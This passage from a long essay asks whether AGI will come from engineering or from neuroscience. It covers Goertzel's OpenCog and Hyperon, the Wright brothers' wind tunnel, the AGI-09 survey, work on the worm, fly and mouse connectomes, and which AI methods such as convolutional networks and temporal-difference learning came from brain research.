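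From Novamente onwards, each system centres on the Atomspace, which stores knowledge as nodes and links, both of which the team calls Atoms. A link can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links, so the system can hold statements about statements. In Hyperon, programs are Atoms too. A program looks for a pattern with blanks, fills in the blanks from what it finds, and writes a result. With the facts "Sam is a frog" and "Sophia is a robot" in the Atomspace, a search for "*x* is a robot" finds Sophia, and the program can add a new statement about her. Because programs and facts have the same form, the system can inspect and rewrite its own methods.

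Several kinds of process work on this shared store. One breeds small programs, keeps those that perform well and varies them. Another decides which Atoms deserve computing time. A third reasons with uncertain facts, and its basic rule, which Goertzel's group published in 2008, comes straight from probability theory. Suppose that the system knows how often an A is a B and how often a B is a C. It estimates how often an A is a C as

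P(C|A) = P(B|A) · P(C|B) + [1 − P(B|A)] · [P(C) − P(B) · P(C|B)] / [1 − P(B)]

The first term covers the A's that are B's, and the second covers the rest. Suppose 90 per cent of the animals in a shelter are dogs and 80 per cent of dogs are friendly. Among animals in general, 20 per cent are dogs and 30 per cent are friendly. The dogs contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Of the animals that are not dogs, (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.80 = 17.5 per cent are friendly, which adds 0.1 × 0.175, or about 0.02. The system estimates that about 74 per cent of the animals in the shelter are friendly. The rule requires no knowledge of neurons, but it does assume that being in the shelter makes no difference to how likely a dog, or any other animal, is to be friendly.

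Goertzel expects general intelligence to come from what he calls cognitive synergy, in which a process that gets stuck passes its problem to another process in a form the second can use. For instance, if the reasoning process cannot prove something, the program-breeding process might find a procedure that works anyway. He took this idea from how different kinds of memory and learning seem to help each other in people. But psychology offers few details of how the handover works, so his team had to invent them.

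### What the systems have achieved

In 2007 Novamente was about 40 per cent complete. Parts of it had already been used in projects for the National Institutes of Health and the US Army's intelligence command, to search for patterns in data and analyse language. Goertzel said that this work did not address the essence of general intelligence, and that no customer wanted to pay for a system that could reflect on itself. OpenCog later controlled a virtual dog that learned tricks by imitation and reward. Goertzel then began a project with Hong Kong Polytechnic University to have it control a character in a game world made of blocks. He chose blocks partly because they are much easier to simulate than the sand and Play-Doh of a real nursery school.

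In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues claimed that Novamente had led to research papers and "some limited practical deployments". OpenCog proved hard to use and scale up. When two of the developers connected it to a neural network library, it ran far more slowly than the networks. This was one reason for starting again with Hyperon.

This is a thin record for a design that its inventor once thought might reach AGI in five years. Some of the parts are useful separately, but the theory depends on them working together at a large scale, and OpenCog could not run at that scale. Three decades of further work did not resolve the doubt Goertzel had in the early 1990s, when his first attempts at self-organizing programs failed and he wondered whether they were too small or simply wrong.

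### What the Wright brothers took from birds

At a conference at Harvard in 2010, Goertzel told the blogger who wrote *Making brains* (2010) that nobody had to reverse-engineer the bird to achieve flight. The blogger favoured whole-brain emulation, which Goertzel granted was sound in principle but thought overcomplicated the problem.

Kurzweil used the history of flight to support the opposite conclusion. He said aviation came from understanding Bernoulli's principle, a subtle relation between the speed of moving air and its pressure. Engineers then amplified the effect until it could lift an airliner. He expected them to do the same with the principles of the brain.

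Birds encouraged the Wright brothers. The National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have* reports that a book on ornithology revived their interest in flight in 1899 and made them wonder why people couldn't fly with something larger based on a bird's features. Birds may also have given them an idea about balance. In May 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to right themselves after a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers' gliders balanced in a similar way, with wires that twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other.

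But Wilbur had already flown a kite with twisting wings in the summer of 1899, so the buzzards may only have confirmed what he knew. Orville later made the same point in a remark that Quotewise reproduces, comparing learning flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician, because the watcher notices the important details only after he knows the trick. Historical Snaps' *Wilbur Wright Quote On Learning Through Experience* (2024) quotes part of a 1901 speech in which Wilbur similarly warned that people who watch a bird suppose it thinks only about flapping, when flapping is a very small part of what it has to attend to.

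The shape of the wings came from measurement. Engineers of the time calculated lift with the formula

L = k · S · V² · C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S the area of the wing in square feet and V the speed of the air in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. The Wrights used the accepted value of k, 0.005, and took values of C from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They worked out that k was about 0.0033, so the accepted figure had inflated their predictions by half. Most of the remaining shortfall arose because Lilienthal's tables were for a wing of a different shape.

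That autumn they built a wooden wind tunnel six feet long and tested as many as 200 miniature wings in it. From the results, they chose long, narrow wings for their successful 1902 glider, and they designed their propellers as rotating wings. Their first powered flight, on 17 December 1903, covered 120 feet.

Goertzel's account fits this history better than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil is right that the Wrights needed to understand something about lift, but they learned it by testing wings they had made, not by first working out how birds fly. Bernoulli's principle, published in 1738, did not show what shape a wing should be, and the mathematical theory that does was only beginning to appear when the brothers flew.

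The comparison with aeroplanes is less helpful to Goertzel on testing. A wing a few inches long behaves enough like a full-sized one for a cheap experiment to guide the design, and everybody can agree on whether an aeroplane has left the ground. Goertzel's parts of a mind worked well enough in a laboratory's data analysis, but this revealed little about whether the whole design would think.

### Researchers at AGI-09

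In March 2009, Ben Goertzel surveyed people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington, with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, and the risk researcher Seth Baum. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) summarizes the answers of 21 participants. Eleven were in academia, six of them doctoral students, and most of the others did research for companies or independent organizations. All but four were actively working on AI.

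Survey respondents predicted which kind of software the first AGIs would use. The options included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, and an integrative design that combined several approaches. A strong majority favoured integration, as Goertzel did. No single technique had strong support from more than a few people, although probability theory did best. The survey also included a question about whether it would be best to copy the human brain as closely as possible, but the summary doesn't include the results, so we don't know what these researchers thought of learning from the brain.

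The evidence is weak even on mixed designs. Goertzel chaired the conference series, and his own approach was a leading example of integration, so attendees were likely to be sympathetic to it. "Several approaches combined" is also a safer answer than any single approach on the list. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* adds that people who go to such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will come.

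The answers on dates are more useful because they bear on Goertzel's forecast that AGI could arrive by 2020 if the funding came. The median participant gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. When asked to imagine an extra 100 billion dollars a year of funding, participants moved their dates by only a few years. (A typing error changed the figure to one billion for some of them.) Several thought that so much money might even slow the field down by drawing scholars into administration. Even in a friendly audience, most people thought AGI by 2020 was much less likely than Goertzel did, and doubted that money would change that.

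### How the forecasts turned out

Nobody had built powerful AGI by 2020. Goertzel could reply that his forecast depended on concerted funding, which his kind of research did not receive. That condition makes the forecast hard to test. His five-year estimate for Novamente is even harder to test, because it also required everything to go right. As predictions of what would happen, both dates were far too early.

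Goertzel's date of around 2040 for learning from the brain could still prove right, too early or too late. His more important claim, that computer science would get there first, is not settled either, but events so far support it. By late 2026, the systems that some people were already calling AGI were large language models, which engineers had built without waiting for an explanation of higher cognition.

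Goertzel was wrong about which kind of engineering would advance fastest. In his 2010 essay he discounted neural networks because they rested on too little knowledge of the brain. This was a strange objection from him, since he had argued for years that software need not follow the brain, and his own probability rule had no basis in neuroscience. Neural networks needed to resemble the brain more closely only if they were meant as models of it. Engineers who wanted useful programs could ignore the resemblance and keep whatever worked, as Goertzel had advised in every other case.

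### Goertzel in 2026

In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) gave 2027–28 as his best guess for human-level AGI and called a breakthrough in 2026 possible but not probable. A chapter heading in his interview with Shapira gives his date as 2029, the same year Kurzweil has named since the early 2000s.

Goertzel doubts that scaling up today's language models will be enough. He complains that assistants forget, and wants them to have a long-term memory that builds up an understanding of a person's goals and a working memory that can keep track of a complicated project. His example, that ChatGPT could not remember a conversation from the previous week, was out of date because OpenAI had given it access to past conversations in 2025. But looking up an old conversation is much less than he is asking for. He also complains that language models state falsehoods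 with confidence, and would connect them to logical reasoning tools that can check what they say about a company's data. His third complaint is that AI art mostly remixes existing styles.

Goertzel's proposed remedy is Hyperon, which now combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. He discounted these networks in 2010, but they have become one of Hyperon's main parts.

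He has also begun to use an idea from neuroscience. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that the visual cortex works by predictive coding, in which each level of the brain tries to predict the activity of the level below and receives back only its errors. In the simplest version, a level has an internal state r and weights W, and it predicts an input x as Wr. The error is

e = x − Wr

The level first adjusts r to reduce the error, which improves its interpretation of the input. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other. Every weight can therefore change while the system is running, using nearby signals. With language models, by contrast, a training program usually passes errors back through the whole network, and the weights stay fixed once people start using the model.

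*ActPC-Geom* (Goertzel, 2025) builds on active predictive coding, which extends predictive coding to choosing actions. Goertzel hopes it will let a network learn continuously and share what it learns with the logical side of Hyperon, which would address the weakness in memory that he sees in current models. He changes the method freely, for example by proposing a different measure of how far a prediction is from the truth, and he calls the approach speculative. Borrowing this idea is compatible with his 2007 objection to waiting for neuroscientists to explain higher cognition, because Rao and Ballard had published it a quarter of a century before he took it up.

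## Can the brain's principles be found without scanning and copying it?

Rao and Ballard proposed predictive coding without a map of the cortex, by building a mathematical model that accounted for how single neurons were known to respond. If neuroscientists can find the brain's other principles in the same way, AGI doesn't need a whole-brain scan. They usually study a circuit by recording its activity, damaging parts of it or tracing its wiring. These methods are hard to judge on a brain because nobody knows the correct explanation to check the results against, so two researchers tried them on a machine whose workings engineers already understood.

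### A video game chip as a test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I computer and Atari's home video games. An earlier team had photographed the silicon of real chips, traced the connections of 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and built a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with an animal's neurons. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

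Electrical engineering students learn what the methods should have found. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It then sends numbers from small stores, called registers, to a circuit that does arithmetic, saves the result and fetches the next instruction. The standard methods returned the following:

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
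| Disable one transistor at a time | Some that only one game seemed to need | Their real jobs, such as adding digits |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few that tracked brightness closely | None of those examined directly controls brightness |
| Compare switching across 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong patterns in the group | What the patterns are for |
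| Average the activity of a region | Rhythms much like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some true routes, such as from the registers to the store for running totals | The route back to the registers, during Pitfall |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | The clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip carries out instructions |

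Disabling transistors gave the most misleading result. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors do general jobs, and a game can fail because it needs a particular job done during startup, but a careless researcher might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

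The methods failed partly because a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If the researchers had made the chip repeat a single sum, they would have learned more from damaging it. They also started without a theory, whereas someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Finally, most of the methods were applied to only one layer of the chip, which is built from transistors that form logic gates, gates that form adders, and adders that form the arithmetic circuit.

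Terrence Sejnowski, who had found Kurzweil's million lines of code plausible, called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He said that brains behave variably, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. Variability and spare circuits make a brain harder to work out than a chip, so they are not a reason to trust the methods. His point about software is better. The 6502 chip can run any program, so none of its parts belongs to one game, whereas in a brain the software is the hardware. Brain regions do specialize, and damage to them reveals more than damage to a transistor. But Zador told Science News that linking functions to areas had not explained how the brain computes.

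Benster gives a more practical reply in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*. Jonas and Kording never tried stimulating small groups of parts and watching what happened, as neuroscientists already do in young zebrafish. A researcher who stimulated one transistor would soon learn that it is a switch. Stimulating a handful would reveal the logic gates, and stimulating a slightly larger group would reveal an adder. With the wiring diagram, the researcher could then piece together the whole hierarchy. This would probably work on the chip, but Benster concedes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has such a hierarchy.

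Jonas and Kording had a perfect scan of the chip and a working copy of it, but their methods could not recover its principles. The copy worked because a transistor's behaviour is simple and well understood, unlike a neuron's.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. In 1986, after fifteen years of work, John White and colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons. The map combined pieces of several worms and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical junctions, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

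A volunteer project called OpenWorm set out in 2011 to simulate an entire worm. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that its leaders expected to succeed by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest, and that a decade of work had not produced a simulated worm that could crawl or eat. The claim about crawling is now out of date. Zanichelli and colleagues report that OpenWorm's model can manage basic movement, and that a 2024 model called BAAIWorm zigzags realistically and combines simple sensory signals. But in the version of OpenWorm they describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back. Following a smell, seeking a comfortable temperature and learning from experience are still goals.

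One obstacle is that a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but often not whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these effects directly by using light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recording how other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs passed their strict test for a reliable effect, and many neurons that share a synapse had no detectable effect on each other.

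The team then simulated the responses that the wiring diagram would predict and scored the match with

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response every time scores 0. Predictions from the wiring scored below 0. Choosing the best possible strength and sign for each connection helped, but the predictions were still poor.

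Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift to cells with no direct connection. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* is a first map of the network they form. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better, though still badly. Part of the remaining error may come from the simulation's assumptions about how neurons behave, so the score may understate how useful the wiring diagram is.

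Researchers also lack complete recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues found no dataset that covers 90 per cent of the worm's neurons. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 head neurons, at fewer than two readings a second. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best of these could forecast activity up to about twenty seconds ahead. Such forecasts are useful, but nobody can explain how the artificial network works either, so it doesn't give a programmer the worm's own method.

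### What the large projects delivered

Blue Brain, the cortical simulation that Goertzel criticized in 2011, began in Lausanne in 2005. In 2015 Markram's team published a digital reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team measured a sample of cells and used rules to fill in the rest, rather than tracing the wiring. The model reproduced the results of several earlier experiments without special adjustment, and it showed how calcium levels can switch a network between synchronized and irregular firing. This was an advance in predicting how cortical tissue behaves, but nobody learned from it what the cortical column computes, which was Goertzel's complaint.

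In 2009 Markram told a TED audience that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, much of it from the European Union. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its aims and management, and the project later replaced its leadership and concentrated on shared tools. It delivered a detailed atlas of the human brain, a computing platform for researchers and two large machines with hardware modelled on neurons. The project was a reasonable success by its revised aims, but it failed to meet Markram's original promise because it did not simulate a human brain. It also did not produce an account of how the cortex learns that engineers could use to build a general intelligence.

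Research on the fruit fly has been more rewarding. In 2024 an international group published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. People spent a combined 33 years correcting the first version, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a simulation with very little extra information. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. When neuron j fires, its effect on neuron i is

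w = c · s · n

Here n is the number of synapses from j to i, and s is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The constant c is the same for the whole brain, and the team found it by trial and error. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that a real fly needs to start feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports 95 per cent accuracy in predicting the fly's motor behaviour. But the 2024 model had no body, so the figure can only describe which neurons respond.

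The success of such a crude simulation is surprising, given how little the worm's wiring predicts. One likely reason is that fly neurons mostly send all-or-nothing pulses, which suit the simple model, and few worm neurons send them. Mineault adds that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. This makes the fly a poor guide to human intelligence. The strengths of the synapses in Shiu's model also never change, so it can't learn or show how a fly learns.

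The fly does offer one clear principle that a person could program. A ring of neurons in its brain acts as a compass. One patch of the ring is active, and the patch moves round as the fly turns. Theorists proposed rings of this kind for rats in the 1990s. Researchers saw one working in a living fly in 2015, and later maps showed which connections push the patch along. What the ring computes is a running total of turns:

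θ(t + Δt) = θ(t) + ω · Δt

where θ is the fly's heading and ω is how fast it is turning. Any programmer could write this line without having heard of the fly.

MICrONS is a better test of the neuroscience route because it mapped the neocortex and aimed to improve AI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched it in 2016 with about 100 million dollars, hoping to find the brain's learning rules and use them in machine learning. Researchers recorded tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while it watched videos, then sliced the tissue and traced its wiring. The results, published in 2025, cover one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and that people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

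One team trained a neural network on the recordings, and the network predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos. Another team found that neurons with similar preferences connect to each other more often than their positions would explain. This principle is familiar, since the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that cells that are active together strengthen their connections. The team also saw a similar pattern in an artificial network that it had trained in the usual way. MICrONS has so far produced excellent data and good predictions, but no learning algorithm that AI developers use in place of backpropagation.

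### Virtual flies in 2026

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems announced that it had given an emulated fly brain a virtual body that walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* notes that the brain was essentially Shiu's 2024 model and that Eon had not yet released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), events in the virtual world stimulate sensory neurons every 15 milliseconds, and a separate model supplies the visual signals. A few neurons then control turning, forward speed and the mouthparts. The 2024 map leaves out the nerve cord that drives a fly's legs, so other software had to turn "forward" into steps. The engineering is impressive, but much of the walking does not come from the copied brain.

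A map of a male fly that includes the nerve cord appeared later that year. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) gives its size as about 166,700 neurons. Enthusiasts soon had virtual flies playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Mineault looked at the projects whose code he could find, and most did not run a complete loop from sensing to moving. The Beat Saber fly had trained too heavily on one song and barely used its eyes. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring, which made the wiring almost irrelevant.

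Copying a human brain is still a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least two trillion gigabytes. Anyone who wants AGI soon therefore has good reason to hope that the brain's principles can be found more cheaply.

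### Byrnes: find the learning algorithm and leave the rest

In his blog essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes accepts that scientists may never explain some brain circuits part by part, but he thinks AGI doesn't depend on their doing so.

Byrnes begins by arguing that evolved machines are untidy. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit worked, but some of its transistors were not acting as on-off switches, and the same design behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. A neuron has many more side effects than a logic gate, so natural selection has had more of them to exploit. Byrnes expects the brain to be full of mechanisms like those in Thompson's circuit.

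His next premise, which also underlies the lobster example, is that people can write ordinary code to do any useful circuit's job. He reasons that a useful circuit must exploit some regularity in the animal's world, which people can discover too. The fly's compass supports this premise, because one line of arithmetic replaces a whole ring of neurons.

Like Mountcastle, Byrnes thinks that the neocortex works in much the same way throughout, so a programmer could reproduce its learning algorithm and let the program acquire its own knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make a similar case in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but nobody can really explain how its trained weights recognize a cat, even though researchers can inspect every weight. Kording had seen the same problem in the chip.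 He and Lillicrap suggest that neuroscientists should study how the brain learns before asking how it works.

They also explain why the learned part is hard to describe briefly. A player can avoid ever losing at noughts and crosses by following three rules, but no short list of rules produces a strong Go player. Most human knowledge is more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones, and nobody could deduce all this from a principle.

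Byrnes's final premise is that engineers know what they want from human intelligence, so they can ignore any feature of the brain that doesn't contribute to it. He later clarified that he thinks it feasible to explain how a nervous system produces a chosen set of behaviours, but hopeless to explain every way it helps an animal survive. The slow progress with the worm is therefore weaker evidence against his view than it seems, because OpenWorm aimed to simulate the whole animal.

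### How far the argument goes

Byrnes concludes only that finding the brain's principles is much easier than understanding the whole brain. If understanding the whole brain would take centuries, finding its principles might still take many decades. He calls his estimate of a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

The comparison with artificial networks also overlooks that engineers understand the learning rules because they wrote them. A neuroscientist is more like someone who receives a trained network and has to work out how it was trained. Lillicrap and Kording use this case to show how little can be learned from the finished weights. Kurzweil's genome argument has the same problem.

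The premise about useful circuits has a deeper problem. Describing what a circuit does is almost enough to program a rhythm or a compass, but for the neocortex it only restates the problem of AGI. A programmer must either discover the neocortex's method, which could be as untidy as Thompson's circuit, or invent another, which is the engineering route. Byrnes would answer that any trick in the neocortex must improve its predictions, models or searches, so it exists for a reason people can understand. That is plausible for each trick separately, but it doesn't show how many tricks there are or that anyone can identify them from outside.

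The learning algorithm may not be enough either. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes agreed that the neocortex needs guidance from older parts of the brain, for example to mark human speech as worth attention. He is much less confident that people can explain those parts. He thinks AGI could do without most human social instincts, though he would like to understand them to make AGI safe. Experience also matters. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether a full account of how a trained network sees would have to include all the pictures it learned from.

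Byrnes shows that failing to explain a worm or a chip completely doesn't rule out the neuroscience route, but he doesn't show that the cortical learning algorithm is within reach. His argument works best for circuits whose functions programmers could already implement.

### What maps can add

A detailed map of a brain's wiring is poorly suited to revealing its learning algorithm. Researchers have to kill the animal and slice up its brain to make the map, so they see the wiring at a single moment. Learning changes the wiring, but nobody can map the same brain at this level of detail before and after a lesson, so researchers have to study learning in living synapses.

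Markram did this before he started Blue Brain. In 1997 he and his colleagues put electrodes into pairs of connected neurons in slices of rat cortex, and found that the order in which the two cells fired decided whether the synapse grew stronger or weaker. The next year Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured the effect at many different intervals. Modellers usually write it as

Δw = A · e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending cell fires first

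Δw = −B · e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving cell fires first

Here Δw is the change in the synapse's strength, Δt is the time between the two pulses, and A, B and τ are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. The effect fades as the gap between the pulses grows to a few hundredths of a second. A person can program this learning rule, and researchers found it without a map of the brain. But it describes only one synapse and doesn't explain how billions of such changes make someone better at chess.

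The study of how animals see movement followed a similar order. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt worked out a rule from the turning movements of a beetle. Let A and B be the brightness at two neighbouring points, and τ a short delay:

R = A(t − τ) · B(t) − A(t) · B(t − τ)

R is positive when something moves from A to B and negative when it moves from B to A. In another model, developed from work on rabbits, one signal blocks the other. According to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes, a 2017 map of the fly's motion circuit did not settle which model was right. Recordings from the cells had already suggested that flies combine the two methods.

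Maps are still useful for testing ideas. If a proposed learning rule requires error signals to travel backwards along certain paths, a map can show whether those paths exist. Lillicrap and Kording recommend using maps to look for large-scale anatomy and repeated circuit patterns, which genes probably specify, and paying less attention to individual connections, which are probably learned. Samples of tissue may be enough for this. Zanichelli and colleagues want complete maps and recordings from the same small animals, to find out which biological details matter before anyone pays to do the same for a mammal. Byrnes himself argued in 2023 for more work on connectomes, partly because maps might help explain the instincts he finds hard to describe.

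It is therefore reasonable to look for the brain's principles without copying a brain, but there is no need to avoid scanning altogether. The programmable rules described here came from theory, behaviour and recordings, and maps helped mainly to check or complete them. None of these rules required a scan of a whole human brain, and evidence from the worm suggests that such a scan would not be enough to find the rest. But each rule covers only a small part of what a brain does, and neither electrode recordings nor maps have yet shown how the neocortex as a whole learns.

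## How much of today's AI came from neuroscience?

AI researchers have had more than eighty years to borrow partial findings like these. If brain research supplied most of the methods in current AI systems, it would be reasonable to expect the missing ones from it too. The methods' names are a poor guide to their origins, because engineers often use words such as "neuron", "memory" and "attention" whether or not they took anything else from the brain.

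### Methods that began with the brain

The artificial neuron has the clearest pedigree. Warren McCulloch was a neurophysiologist and Walter Pitts a logician, and by 1943 physiologists knew that a nerve cell sends either a full pulse or none. McCulloch and Pitts treated the pulse as a true-or-false statement. Their neuron fires when enough of its inputs are active:

output = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

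This neuron computes "and" when it has two inputs and a threshold θ of 2, and "or" when the threshold is 1. An inhibitory input, which stops the neuron from firing, provides "not". Combinations of these neurons can form any logical circuit. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added adjustable weights and a rule for learning them.

Most units in a modern network pass on a number instead of a pulse, and they leave out nearly everything else that physiologists have learned about neurons since 1943. In *Science* in 2019, the computer scientist Shimon Ullman described deep networks as a "highly reductionist approach" to modelling cortical circuits.

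Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, also started from recordings of brain cells. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in one small part of the scene, called the cell's receptive field. Many of these "simple cells" respond most strongly to a bar or edge at one angle. In 1962 they described "complex cells", which also respond most strongly to one angle but keep responding if the bar moves slightly, and suggested that each one combines signals from several simple cells. Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, copied this arrangement in 1980 in a network called the neocognitron, which alternates layers of units modeled on simple and complex cells. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

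The central operation is a convolution:

y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

Here x is the picture, y is the layer's output, and w is a small grid of weights that the program slides over the picture. Because the layer uses the same detector at every position, a 3-by-3 grid needs only nine weights. Connecting every pixel of a 28-by-28 picture to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 614,656 weights.

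Real visual cortex does not do this exactly. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, reviewed the original papers in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). Hubel and Wiesel had found receptive fields from 4 to 10 degrees across, some with a narrow centre and wide flanks, others lopsided. Some cells responded to only one eye and others to either. In 1974 they showed that the fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Gershman concludes that convolutional networks contradicted the biology from the beginning, and that this contradiction made them practical.

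He is right about the shared weights. But Hubel and Wiesel's work gave Fukushima the idea of repeating similar detectors across a scene and pooling their signals in stages, which engineers still use. Convolutional networks therefore count as an idea AI took from neuroscience, with an important engineering change.

### The prediction error

A program that learns by trial and error has to work out which of its earlier moves deserve credit for a later reward. In temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in full in 1988, the program keeps an estimate V of how much reward it can expect from each situation. After every step it computes an error:

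δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means that things have turned out better than the program expected. It then changes its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

V(now) ← V(now) + α · δ

Suppose that a monkey sees a light and then receives juice worth 1, and that the trial ends there, so V(next) is 0. The error at the moment when the juice is due depends on what the monkey has learned to expect:

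| Event | r | γ · V(next) | V(now) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Fire a burst |
| Predicted juice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Change little |
| Predicted juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Fire less than usual |

As the monkey learns, it moves from the first row to the second. If α is 0.2, V rises to 0.2 after one trial, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten, so the error shrinks from 1 to 0.11. Meanwhile, an error appears at the light, because the monkey can't tell when the light will come on and so expects almost nothing beforehand. If γ is 0.9, this error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.

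The last column of the table comes from recordings in monkeys. Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send the chemical dopamine to much of the brain. In *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, Hollerman and Schultz (1998) recorded these neurons while monkeys learned which pictures led to a drink. The neurons responded strongly to the drink in early trials and less as the monkeys learned to predict it. They also responded when the drink came at an unexpected time, and their activity dipped when it did not come at the expected time.

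Wolfram Schultz had been publishing such recordings since about 1990, before anyone could explain them well. Montague et al. (1996) applied temporal-difference theory to his results. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Read Montague recalls that journals rejected the paper seven times. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) brought the theory and the recordings together, and the prediction error soon became one of the best-known ideas in neuroscience.

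So computer science had the algorithm about eight years before neuroscientists used it to explain dopamine. Psychologists had part of the idea earlier. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns in proportion to the gap between the reward it gets and the reward it expects. Their rule treats each trial as a single event, whereas Sutton's works from moment to moment and uses later predictions to correct earlier ones. Arthur Samuel's draughts program did something similar in 1959, when it adjusted its score for a position towards its score for positions a few moves later.

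Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto knew the psychology well and wanted to explain how animals learn, but Gershman doubts that the animal data gave them the algorithm for temporal-difference learning. He points out that their 1981 and 1990 papers on conditioning drew on much the same experiments, yet only the later one used the algorithm. Sutton had worked it out in between by getting clearer about the engineering problem, and dopamine played no part in the design.

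Work on the theory continues. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dopamine causes learning or only accompanies it. Instead of a real reward, the researchers gave mice bursts of light that activated their dopamine neurons, and the mice kept adjusting their choices to earn more. The stimulation was enough to create signals of expected value in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine.

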